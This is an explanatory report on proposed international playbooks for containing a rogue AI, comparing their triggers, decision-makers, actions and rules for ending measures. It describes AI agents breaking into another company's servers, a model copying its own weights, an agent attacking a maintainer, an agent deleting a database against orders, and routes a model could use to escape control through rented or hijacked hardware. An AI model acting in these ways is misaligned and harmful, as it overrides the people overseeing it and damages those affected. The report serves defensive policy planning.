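# Pre-authorized international playbooks for containing a rogue AI

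## What a rogue AI emergency is and what advance authorization would change

A pre-authorized international playbook for containing a rogue AI is a plan that states would agree on before an emergency. It would specify what counts as the emergency, who may give orders, what internet companies, data-center companies and governments would then do, and when they would stop. Unlike ordinary guidelines, it would include officials' permission in advance, so that once a stated condition holds, the named people can take the named actions without seeking approval again. Stock exchanges work this way on a small scale, with trading halts that start automatically when prices fall past a fixed limit.

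In a 1951 speech, the British mathematician Alan Turing raised the possibility that intelligent machines would one day "take control" (CBS News, *Could AI really take over the internet?*, 2026). But Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, noted that most of the work on what to do after an AI system has escaped human control had appeared within the previous year. As of October 2026, that work consists of proposals, and no pre-authorized international playbook appears to be in force.

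### Loss of control, rogue AI and containment

Researchers do not agree on what "loss of control" means, but a playbook needs a settled definition because every step in it depends on a finding that control has been lost. The definition with the widest group of experts behind it comes from Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. They reserve the term for situations in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many kinds of task) "operate outside of anyone's control", and in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Under the second condition, a program that deletes the wrong files is not a case of lost control if its operator can switch it off. They also leave aside the slow version,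 in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the American research institute RAND, sets a lower bar. Its definition requires only that "human oversight fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. An episode might qualify even if oversight recovered the next day.

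Newer texts define the term differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires "no clear path to regaining control", and adds that people could bring this about by deliberately releasing a highly autonomous system. A playbook triggered only by an escape would miss that case. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, in its first report, set the threshold at the point where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, as the Hindustan Times reported in *‘Significant loss of control’*.

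The choice of wording decides whether an emergency has already happened. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has said that significant loss-of-control events are occurring now. He pointed to the July 2026 incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. (An agent is an AI system that carries out many steps on its own, using tools such as a web browser.) He has a good case under the UN panel's wording but a weak one under the Safety Report's, since OpenAI was able to stop the agents. A state that adopted the UN panel's looser wording would have to be ready to act several times a year. With the stricter wording, it would risk acting too late, because by the time anyone can show that regaining control is "extremely costly", the easiest time to act has passed.

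A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against its operators' instructions and resists or escapes their control. Journalists use the word more loosely. *AI industry debate*, an explainer in The Korea Times, applies "goes rogue" to an agent that takes any action beyond the task it was asked to perform. Neither usage requires the system to have wishes of its own, but some researchers dislike the word because it suggests that. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said of the summer's incidents that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" behind very lax security (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). His point is fair when considering blame and prevention, but it matters less to the people who have to respond, because software that copies itself from machine to machine does the same damage whether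 a bad objective or a badly designed reward set it going.

Gruetzemacher draws a different distinction that does change the response, between adversarial loss of control, where a system works against the people trying to stop it, and accidental loss of control, where many systems interact too fast for anyone to supervise. For accidents he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic, quickly reversible interruptions that engineers install beforehand, because breaking the connection ends the problem. A rogue AI may adapt to each countermeasure, so he recommends escalatory measures against it. These are deliberate steps that an official authorizes at a set level and that stay in place until somebody has verified that the threat is gone.

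Containment means measures that stop an AI system from acting or spreading, whether or not they remove it. Gruetzemacher treats removal as a separate, later job. In his account, containment works by cutting off what an AI system needs to run, above all computers, networks and electricity. Private companies own much of this infrastructure, including carriers, which transport internet traffic between networks, and cloud providers, which rent out computing power in their data centers. Any playbook therefore has to give instructions to firms as well as ministries.

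### Why one owner or one state cannot stop it

An AI model is a large file of numbers together with the software that runs it. While the only copy is on the developer's machines, the developer can stop it by shutting them down. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on technological risk, described to Ortutay how a model could escape that control. It could contact a cloud provider and arrange to run on rented hardware, either paying for the service itself or running without the knowledge of the people who pay. There would then be "no one to turn you off", as he put it. The model could then spread by breaking into more machines or by getting money, for instance in Bitcoin.

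Each party can now stop only the part of a rogue AI that it controls. The developer can delete its original, but that doesn't affect the copies. A cloud provider can close accounts in its own data centers but not in a competitor's. A carrier can drop traffic that crosses its own network, but the copies may reach one another by another route. A government can give orders to companies on its territory, but those orders don't cover a copy in another country. John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist who considers the scenario unrealistic at present, told Ortutay that operators would be shutting the model down "here and there" while it reappeared in Russia, where they could not reach it. Gruetzemacher argues that stopping a system entrenched across borders will take either coordination or one state violating another's sovereignty.

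States have ordinary ways to get a foreign company to act. A court can issue an order, but it needs an applicant, evidence and a respondent it has power over, and each new respondent requires a new order. A regulator can act only where a statute gives it the power, and few legislators wrote those statutes with self-copying software in mind. A diplomatic request passes through foreign ministries to an official who may refuse it or lack the authority to grant it. These procedures are deliberately slow, to protect people against hasty orders, but the delay could determine whether a rogue AI is contained. Gruetzemacher warns that some kinds of loss of control could unfold faster than human decision cycles, and Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

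Their warning also shows a limit of advance permission, which shortens the time between detecting an incident and acting on it but does not speed up detection. In the July incident, the intruders were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July, according to the dates in the Hindustan Times. Advance permission would not have shortened the six days between the end of the intrusion and OpenAI noticing the activity.

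### The four parts of a playbook

Any playbook has to specify a trigger, a decision-maker and an action. The trigger is the event or finding that puts the playbook into effect. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response, and AI companies' safety frameworks do not agree on how to escalate one. The decision-maker is the person or body that confirms the trigger and gives the order. This may be a minister, a regulator's duty officer or, for a circuit breaker, an engineer who set the limit months earlier. The action is the list of steps that carriers, cloud providers and governments then take, written in enough detail for a night shift to carry out.

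A playbook needs a rule for when containment measures end, which is the part drafters are most likely to neglect. If officials lift containment too early, the emergency may begin again because, as Gruetzemacher points out, a contained system might have left dormant copies on other devices. But never lifting it would make an emergency power permanent.

A hypothetical case shows the difference a written plan makes. Late on a Saturday, a cloud provider in Ireland notices that forty accounts, all using the same stolen credit card, are running copies of an AI model its staff do not recognize. A laboratory in Canada identifies the model as its own. An agent had copied it out of a test environment. More copies are running in Brazil and Japan.

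Suppose first that everyone improvises. The Irish company closes its forty accounts for fraud, which its contracts allow, but its lawyers will not let it send customer records to a foreign laboratory. Canadian officials call Brasília and cannot find out whether the police, the telecoms regulator or the army is responsible. The Japanese provider asks for proof, and the laboratory hesitates because the proof would reveal how its model works. By the time a judge asks on Monday which company the order should name, the copies are running on other accounts.

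Now suppose the four states had signed a playbook. It is triggered when unauthorized copies are running in at least two member states and a laboratory confirms that the files match. A duty officer in each capital, whose number the others already have, checks the match and signs. The providers freeze the accounts, keep an image of each machine as evidence and search for the same file elsewhere. Carriers block the addresses the copies use to reach one another. The blocks lapse after 72 hours unless the officers renew them.

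The states argued about law and liability a year earlier, when they agreed the plan, so they did not have to do so that weekend. But the plan also removed a safeguard, the chance to object before being cut off. If the matching file had been a licensed copy belonging to a hospital's software supplier, the same officers would have cut off that supplier in several countries before hearing from it. The plan also doesn't cover states that haven't signed it, so a copy in a fifth state would still be running.

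### How seriously experts take the risk

Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems showed early signs of the capabilities relevant to loss of control, though not at levels that would enable it. They wrote that loss of control would require capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that gives the system the access it needs. Agents still failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress, and models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent a cloud server. In one laboratory study, however, a model copied to a new server what the experimenters had presented to it as its own code and weights (the file of numbers that makes up a model). Some of the experts they surveyed regard human extinction as a plausible outcome, while others expect that the capabilities will never arrive or that monitoring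 will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous", but wrote that managing it could still require substantial advance preparation.

Their finding about current systems is dated. The test results they reproduced on tasks related to self-copying came from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which developers have since far surpassed, and they published five months before the July incident.

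That incident prompted the best-known warning of the year, an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published on 12 September 2026. He worried that in 6–12 months, between March and September 2027, a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers under common command). Franzen (2026) reproduced this passage in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*. Amodei put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

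The headlines were blunter than Amodei's essay. In the passage on swarms, he described what a swarm might be able to do but gave no probability. The longer extract in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* shows he wrote that catastrophe would require greater capabilities than the July agents had, combined with a similar degree of misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developers intended.

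Security specialists responded within days. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reported that experts thought such a botnet might not be feasible. The main technical reason, Thickstun told Ortutay, is that the most capable models need massive data centers just to run, and few places in the world could host them. He said he would find the fear more realistic if there were evidence that a model can replicate itself on other systems.

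In October 2026 Anthropic reported experiments with models of 30 billion parameters or fewer, which is medium-sized by current standards. According to *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (Global News, 2026), the models could perform many of the individual steps of self-replication but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. They did copy themselves across a simplified test network. Anthropic suggested that such a model could assemble its computing power from cheap hijacked household devices, and that it would be hard to stop because "there's no centralized point to shut off". Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the post an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". He had already called fears of an AI "cyber-Armageddon" overdone, in an article quoted in *Is AI becoming feral?*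 (Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez). Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver noted that the tests took place in controlled conditions but still found the result worrying.

Anthropic's experiments weaken Thickstun's objection but don't refute it. They suggest that a model small enough to run on stolen hardware can copy itself in a laboratory. It is still unclear whether such a model could stay ahead of defenders on the real internet, but the people drafting a playbook have to take a view, because each answer calls for a different plan. If only large data centers can host a dangerous model, a few dozen cloud providers could probably contain it. If televisions can host one, closing cloud accounts would miss most of the copies, and the work would fall to carriers and device makers.

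## What has been proposed, and by whom

Since 2024, scientists, research institutes and a legal scholar have proposed that states prepare together for an AI emergency. Most ask governments to write a playbook, and a few work out a single part in some detail, but none has written a complete one.

In July 2024, Akash Wasil and three co-authors published *AI Emergency Preparedness*, an early study of how well the US federal government could detect and respond to three threats: an AI system that escapes human control, the theft of a model's weights by a foreign actor, and users who get past a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They borrowed methods from counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for threats without knowing what form they will take or when they will come. The study could assume a chain of command because it covered a single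 government, but there is none between states, so anyone who proposes an international plan has to say what would take its place.

### Agreements between safety authorities

Two months later, Chinese and Western AI scientists met in Venice for the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that began at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023. Participants included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and the governance specialists Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins, according to the organizers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*.

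IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls on each state to set up an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents on its territory. These authorities would then draw up a global contingency plan together. Under "emergency preparedness agreements", they would commit to registering models, disclosing information, reporting incidents, setting tripwires and keeping contingency plans. An international body would convene the authorities and ensure that every state adopted a minimum set of measures.

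This design relies on national authorities, which can have legal power over the cloud providers in their countries. An international body would need a treaty to get that power. The design's weakness is that it has no contingency plan. The scientists did not say what a tripwire would measure. The nearest thing in their statement is the early-warning threshold, a level of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. The group had drawn its red lines earlier that year in Beijing. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, summarizes them as a ban on systems that can replicate, improve themselves, seek power or deceive their creators, or that enable people to build weapons of mass destruction and conduct cyberattacks. A model that reaches an early-warning threshold would face stricter tests before release. That would not help officials dealing with a model that passed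 its tests and then escaped, or one its developer never submitted.

They were just as brief about actions. They suggested automatic checks that would shut a model down if someone ran it outside the conditions in which its developer had shown it to be safe. These checks work only while the developer's safety software runs alongside the model, and a copy on stolen hardware might run without it.

The text is a statement by scientists, so it binds no government. The participants suggested that states could enforce common standards by making access to their markets conditional on compliance. That pressure could change how a company develops its models over several years, but it would not help contain a model that has just escaped. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu who helped convene the meeting, said that many governments, including China's, had drawn on IDAIS statements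 when making policy. He did not name a policy that contains the emergency agreements. When the group met in Shanghai in July 2025, its main requests concerned safety assurances from developers, red lines that states can verify, and research into safer designs, and no longer included emergency agreements.

### An emergency plan under the United Nations

In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, Jon Truby, who holds a UNESCO chair in AI law and sustainability in Singapore, comes closer to describing what the plan would contain. He argues that governments already have the legal tools for an AI emergency and need only agree on how and when to use them.

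His playbook would begin with common triggers and a severity scale, so that officials know when a routine incident should become an international alert. It would name a global coordinator who could quickly bring together technical experts, police and disaster specialists. Countries and companies would use compatible reporting systems that pass on essential information within minutes. Governments would keep ways to reach the public without the internet, such as authenticated radio broadcasts. The playbook would also list measures for containment and for keeping services running, such as slowing high-risk AI services or switching critical infrastructure to manual control.

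Truby defines an AI emergency as an extraordinary event, caused by the development, use or malfunction of AI, that risks severe harm across borders and that no single country could cope with. Officials could act on suspicion that AI was involved, since the first signs would probably look like an ordinary outage and proof might never come. But the danger must still be severe and beyond one country's capacity, so forty fraudulent cloud accounts in Ireland might not qualify, even though containment would be easiest at that point.

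He draws on four existing arrangements. The International Health Regulations allow the World Health Organization (WHO) to declare a global health emergency, and treaties on nuclear accidents oblige states to warn others quickly when radiation could cross a border. Telecommunications agreements remove legal obstacles to bringing in emergency satellite equipment, and cybercrime conventions give police forces round-the-clock contact points. All four help states warn or assist one another, but none lets an outside body order a company in another country to switch something off. They are therefore better models for warning than for containment.

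Truby would place the system within the United Nations, because an AI emergency would cross alliance lines and many countries lack AI expertise. He also thinks the UN would add legitimacy and restraint, since emergency powers over networks that billions of people use must be lawful, proportionate and open to review. Each country would name a 24-hour contact point, check whether its emergency laws cover AI infrastructure, and take part in joint exercises. He does not want a new agency. He leaves open what the triggers should be and whether the coordinator could do more than call a meeting.

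Truby then wrote about a harder case, a superintelligent system that escapes human control. According to a summary by his institute, the Centre for International Law, *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* again proposes a UN-backed framework, this time with warning signs, crisis triggers, shutdown measures and a single authorized channel for communication and containment. It also asks who could legitimately speak for humanity if people had to negotiate with such a system. The single channel is meant to keep governments and companies from reacting separately and getting in each other's way, but it would also delay a company that could have acted immediately. Truby warns that such a system would probably have anticipated human responses, which is a problem for a plan that governments would publish.

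### Red lines that start a procedure

Some of the same scientists kept campaigning for red lines. In September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state, urged governments in *Red Lines* to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines for AI that were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They did not say what the red lines should be. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* predicted that the call would change little in practice, largely because of American opposition. By mid-October 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

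A red line only prohibits developers from doing something, so a playbook also needs to set out what happens when somebody crosses it. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues proposed that breaching a red line should activate tools that states and international organizations had prepared beforehand.

Wilkinson and colleagues think binding cooperation on AI is close to impossible at present, because the United States sees no reason to constrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights. A crisis could change that. The Chernobyl disaster led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new banking rules and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial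 regulators. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the success after 2008 to four conditions: the harm fell on the major powers alike, institutions already existed, people agreed on the facts, and authority was concentrated.

COVID-19 is their counterexample, and it bears directly on Truby's proposal. The WHO declared an emergency in January 2020, as its regulations allow, but governments responded differently, from Sweden's voluntary measures to China's strict "zero-COVID" policy. The WHO had no means of enforcement. A UN coordinator for AI emergencies would probably start from a similar position, able to declare an emergency but not to make states respond.

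Wilkinson and colleagues want states to draft treaties now and keep them ready for a crisis. Negotiators would settle the scope, main obligations and technical language. They would write the text in modules so that governments could pick the parts that fit the emergency. Negotiators could leave enforcement, cost-sharing and limits on sovereignty until the treaty was about to come into force. The precedent is a 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, that phases down a group of refrigerant gases. American-led drafters had the text ready years before states adopted it.

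That example supports the case for preparation but offers little evidence about emergencies, because the amendment took effect in 2019, more than two years after states adopted it, and a rogue AI could spread in days. A draft treaty also doesn't give anyone permission to act. Wilkinson and colleagues concede that whether states use their prepared texts will still depend on political will at the time, and pre-authorization is supposed to remove that dependence. They would also postpone questions about enforcement and sovereignty, and leaving those unresolved would stop a Canadian official from getting a Brazilian company to close an account.

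As a faster option, they propose protocols that international organizations can adopt under their existing mandates, without a new agreement between states. The Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks that involve AI, and the UN's Office on Digital and Emerging Technology could write protocols for AI incidents that cross borders. Crossing a red line would trigger these protocols. For example, using AI to design biological weapons would trigger threat reporting. This is the clearest link between a trigger and an action in any of the international proposals. However, the action is only a report, and neither organization can order a carrier to drop traffic.

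Their proposal comes closest to pre-authorization at the national level, where they want governments to create emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions defined beforehand. Officials could then demand data quickly, impose temporary restrictions on operations and open international channels, subject to judicial limits and public scrutiny. Each government would write its own conditions, so unless governments coordinated them, the same copies of a model could be treated as an emergency in Ireland and as ordinary fraud in Japan.

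Wilkinson and colleagues would rely on the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, for technical judgment. They would give the institutes formal duties in a crisis and create cross-border rapid-response teams, beginning with allies that already share intelligence. This starting group would leave out many of the countries where copies of a rogue AI might run. Even among allies, access to models can depend on politics. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported that the Trump administration had blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing until 11 October 2026.

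Wilkinson and colleagues also want companies to prepare synchronized responses to breaches of agreed red lines, including model shutdowns and software patches. They recommend circuit breakers too, meaning mechanisms inside a model that trip when its output meets some condition, such as solving the main problem holding up a chemical attack. These limit what a model tells its users but would not cut the connection between copies on different networks.

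### Appeals after the July 2026 incident

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the proposals came from larger groups and covered less of a containment plan. A coalition of scientists, lawmakers and civil society organizations called for inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms on 25 September 2026, at a conference AI Safety Connect held alongside the UN General Assembly. El Cronista published a report on the call by the Spanish news agency EFE.

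To justify inspections, the speakers cited the Hugging Face break-in and breaches in Australia's public healthcare system that independent researchers discovered before the technology companies did. A trigger that depends on a company noticing and reporting its own failure would have missed the Australian breaches. Among those who argued for shutdown mechanisms were Nick Moës, head of The Future Society, a nonprofit whose researchers Jeanmaire and Boger had published work on AI incident response in 2025, and Adam Gleave, head of the research organization FAR.AI. They attributed the absence of a catastrophe so far to luck or to the narrow goals the models happened to be pursuing. In EFE's account, the coalition did not say who could order a shutdown, on what evidence or under what law.

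Speakers also suggested that progress is possible without a treaty. They argued that advanced models cost so much to train that companies will not build a separate version for each jurisdiction and will instead follow the strictest standard everywhere. If so, a requirement in California or the European Union could put an off switch in models used around the world. It would not settle who may use the switch when a model is running in a country that never passed the requirement.

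*Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an IPS Journal article by a former chief of staff at the OECD, reports that Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries proposed common safety protocols, mandatory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency to oversee the most advanced AI. The article criticizes the UN Security Council for not considering the plan when it discussed AI in September, and notes that governments founded the International Energy Agency quickly after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Most of the proposed measures apply before a model's release. An agency with inspectors and technical staff could take on emergency duties later, but states would have to grant it those duties.

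A 2025 draft treaty also emphasizes prevention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training and track chips to verify the limits. The chip records would also help officials find an escaped model that needs a large data center to run, but would be of little use against one small enough to run on household devices.

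On 13 October 2026, scientists from 34 countries published an open letter on the security of AI systems capable of cyberattacks. It had 406 signatures, including Hinton's and Bengio's, according to Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026). The scientists want an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of failures. Organizations would have to report every containment failure, and the reports would eventually become public. For now, the scientists recommend air-gapping such models, or keeping them disconnected from outside networks. CNA noted that the signatories consider voluntary commitments by companies insufficient.

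The signatories use "containment" to mean restricting what a system can reach from the environment in which it runs. Laboratories do this before a system escapes, while containment in a playbook begins after an escape. The signatories did not ask for the proposed body to have the power to order a shutdown. Arab48 pointed out that the letter gives the body no legal authority over laboratories and that governments would still have to help create it.

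*Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the signatories describing some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales who signed, said that basic steps such as isolating the test environment would have prevented some of the breaches. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He regards the incidents mainly as engineering failures, not evidence of a threat to humanity's existence. His view is compatible with better isolation but weakens the case for emergency powers, because governments have less need of a plan for shutting down networks if better engineering can prevent these incidents.

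The registry may be the most useful part of the letter for a playbook. Drafters need to know how often each kind of incident occurs, or they will write triggers that fire every month or never, and companies currently hold most of that information. Walsh compared the registry to the way the whole aviation industry learns from accident investigations. He added that countries could cooperate on reporting without adopting the same regulations, which makes a registry easier to agree on than most of the other proposals.

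Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested an international "technology stability board" to regulate the testing, evaluation and release of models, including incident reporting, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. The board may compete with the regulator proposed in the scientists' letter. Solomon discussed the idea with his G7 counterparts in September. A few days before the letter appeared, the European Union's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the bloc's AI Act was sufficient to deal with the risks from rogue AI.

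### How the proposals compare

The table shows what each international proposal requests for each of the four parts of a playbook. "None" means that the proposers asked for nothing for that part, or that press accounts of their proposal mention no such request.

| Proposal | Trigger | Decision-maker | Actions | Rule for ending measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' statement in Venice, 2024 (IDAIS) | Tripwires, not defined | National safety authorities; an international body convenes them | Contingency plans, not yet written | None |
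| UN emergency plan (Truby) | Common triggers and a severity scale, not yet written; suspicion of AI involvement is enough | A UN coordinator who can convene | Slowing high-risk AI services, manual control of infrastructure | None, though powers must be open to review |
| Chatham House paper, March 2026 (Wilkinson and colleagues) | Breach of agreed red lines; conditions that each government defines | Governments at home; international organizations within their mandates | Data requests, restrictions on operations, model shutdowns | None, though restrictions are to be temporary |
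| Plan by Finland, Norway and others (IPS Journal) | None | An international agency, emergency powers not stated | Assessments and evaluations before release | None |
| AI Safety Connect call, September 2026 (El Cronista) | None | None | Inspections and emergency shutdown | None |
| Open letter, October 2026 (CNA) | A containment failure, which leads to a report | None; the body would set standards and keep the registry | Air-gapping and reporting | None |

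No proposal in the table has a rule for ending the measures, which makes this the most common omission. Truby wants emergency powers to be open to review, and Wilkinson and colleagues call their restrictions temporary, but neither sets an end date or says what officials would have to verify before lifting the measures. One likely reason is that the proposers were trying to persuade reluctant governments to act at all.

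The decision-maker is the next weakest part of the proposals. Several name somebody who could call a meeting, set standards or act at home, but none gives anyone the power to order action in another country. Triggers are mostly named but not defined, although Gruetzemacher's severity classes partly define them. The actions concern AI developers and public infrastructure far more than the companies that would have to carry out much of the containment, and no proposal gives a carrier an instruction it could follow.

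## Setting the trigger and the evidence it needs

Drafters have three ways to write a trigger. They can name an event, such as a laboratory finding its model on computers it does not own. They can name a capability, such as a model passing a test of whether it can copy itself. Or they can let a panel of experts decide when the trigger has been met. Researchers know most about how event triggers fail, because some are already law.

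### Events, capabilities and expert judgment

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident should trigger international coordination and tested them on ten real incidents. They classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The criteria worked well when an incident began at a definite moment, did serious damage by itself and plainly involved an AI system. One such case was a cyber-espionage campaign in which a group linked to China used Anthropic's coding tool against infrastructure in several countries.

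Existing laws did worse, mainly because they generally require harm to have occurred. Under SB 53, a 2025 California law on advanced AI, the escape or theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer can see the weights leave but not what happens next, and a hospital whose systems fail as a result has no way of knowing that a stolen model was the cause. The EU's AI Act also requires harm for nearly all of its "serious incidents". Gomez and colleagues found only one provision in the two laws that applies without confirmed harm, a Californian clause on models that deceive their developer to subvert controls.

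An alternative proposal borrows from public health, where a country must notify the WHO of even a single case of smallpox. Any of three events would trigger immediate escalation: a model's weights leave the developer's control, the developer loses control of the model, or a model helps someone toward a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The proposal justifies acting before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the damage. An escaped model would usually meet the conditions on time and visibility, but people will argue about the likelihood of harm.

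The smallpox comparison is limited because a laboratory can confirm smallpox from a sample, but no such test exists for lost control. In one of the ten incidents, an autonomous coding agent researched a software maintainer who had rejected its code and then attacked him publicly. The incident was classified as an "alert", although nobody had identified the agent's operator or its underlying model. One could argue that an agent without a known operator is already outside anyone's control. A playbook that uses the phrase "lost control" has to specify who must have failed to stop the system, by what means and for how long.

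Event triggers can also miss harm that is spread across many small incidents. SB 53 treats each incident separately, and its numerical thresholds are high: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property losses. Forty fraudulent accounts in Ireland and thirty in Brazil would look like two minor frauds. The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance require firms to add together incidents that share a root cause, and Gomez and colleagues copied the idea. For a rogue AI, the shared cause would be the same model file on different machines. But drafters should be careful about copying the financial thresholds. One of them is a disruption lasting more than 24 hours, which is a long time when the software can copy itself.

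A capability trigger could work earlier, since a developer can test a model before anyone gets hurt. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argue that nobody can write a reliable one yet. Researchers disagree about which capabilities a system needs to escape control, what those capabilities consist of (whether self-copying is strictly necessary, for example) and at what level each becomes dangerous. AI companies had their own thresholds in 2025, but these measured different things. One of Anthropic's would be reached when AI could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and one of Google DeepMind's when AI progress accelerated substantially. Neither company presented its threshold as a test for loss of control, and such thresholds seldom account for capabilities that become dangerous only in combination.

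The tests are also unreliable. Somani and colleagues noted that detection depends on developers' own evaluations and monitoring, with little independent checking, and that a model may behave differently under test. Anyone can modify an openly released model without being observed. Even with better tests, a trigger based on capability alone would fire on the day of release and stay on, because a capability is a lasting property of a model. Capability is more useful for deciding how seriously to take an event. An unauthorized copy of a model that is good at hacking deserves a faster response than a copy of one that isn't.

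Experts can weigh evidence that a playbook's drafters did not foresee, but they disagree, as Stuart Russell and Vishal Misra did over the July incident. Gomez and colleagues concede that other assessors might have classified some of their ten incidents differently. Expert panels are also slow to convene, and the people who know the most about an escaped model work for the company that lost it, which has the least incentive to report the loss. The decisive judgment may fall to generalists anyway, such as the senior officials whose emergency meetings RAND simulates in its exercises on advanced AI.

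A sensible trigger would start from an event and use the model's known capabilities to judge how dangerous the event is. Expert confirmation would be required only for measures that do serious damage themselves.

### Warning signs and degrees of lost control

Somani and colleagues list three warning signs that researchers have already seen in advanced models: deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, lists seven. It keeps deception and self-preservation and adds scheming, manipulation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, pursuit of a goal that only resembled the intended one in training, and gradual drift in behavior. It counts replication under self-preservation and resource acquisition.

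All seven signs have already appeared in experiments, academic research or products in use, so a trigger that fired on any one of them would have fired many times. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues instead propose warning levels from 0 to 5, based on where the signs appear and how many appear together. At Level 1, they appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 3 involves repeated incidents in real use, or two or more signs in the same system. At Level 4, incidents are widespread, three or more signs appear in a single case, and there is measurable harm. At Level 5, the means of control have failed.

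The July incident shows how hard it would be to apply these levels. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were under test at OpenAI, which suggests Level 1, but they entered a real company's servers, which suggests a higher level. A playbook should classify an incident by where its effects occur, whatever the developer was doing at the time. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also admit that by Level 4 the systems may already be in use on a large scale, and that there may then be too little time between detection and intervention to contain them. Their levels are more useful for deciding when to prepare than when to cut a connection.

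Stix and colleagues approach the problem from the other end, by asking how bad the outcome is. They call their study a playbook, although most of its advice concerns what AI systems should be allowed to do before anything goes wrong. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They then sorted possible outcomes into three degrees:

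| Degree | What happens | Boundary | Concrete scenarios found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion in damage | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | Between the other two degrees | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction | An existential catastrophe | 4 |

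The $1.4 billion boundary is an inflation-adjusted US government figure from 2011 for the loss at which a cyberattack on data counted as a national-level event. Stix and colleagues place some incidents below it, such as a coding agent wiping a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. They worry that calling such incidents loss of control would be "crying wolf" and make people skeptical of real cases. That is a good reason for a playbook to ask only for a report after a Deviation.

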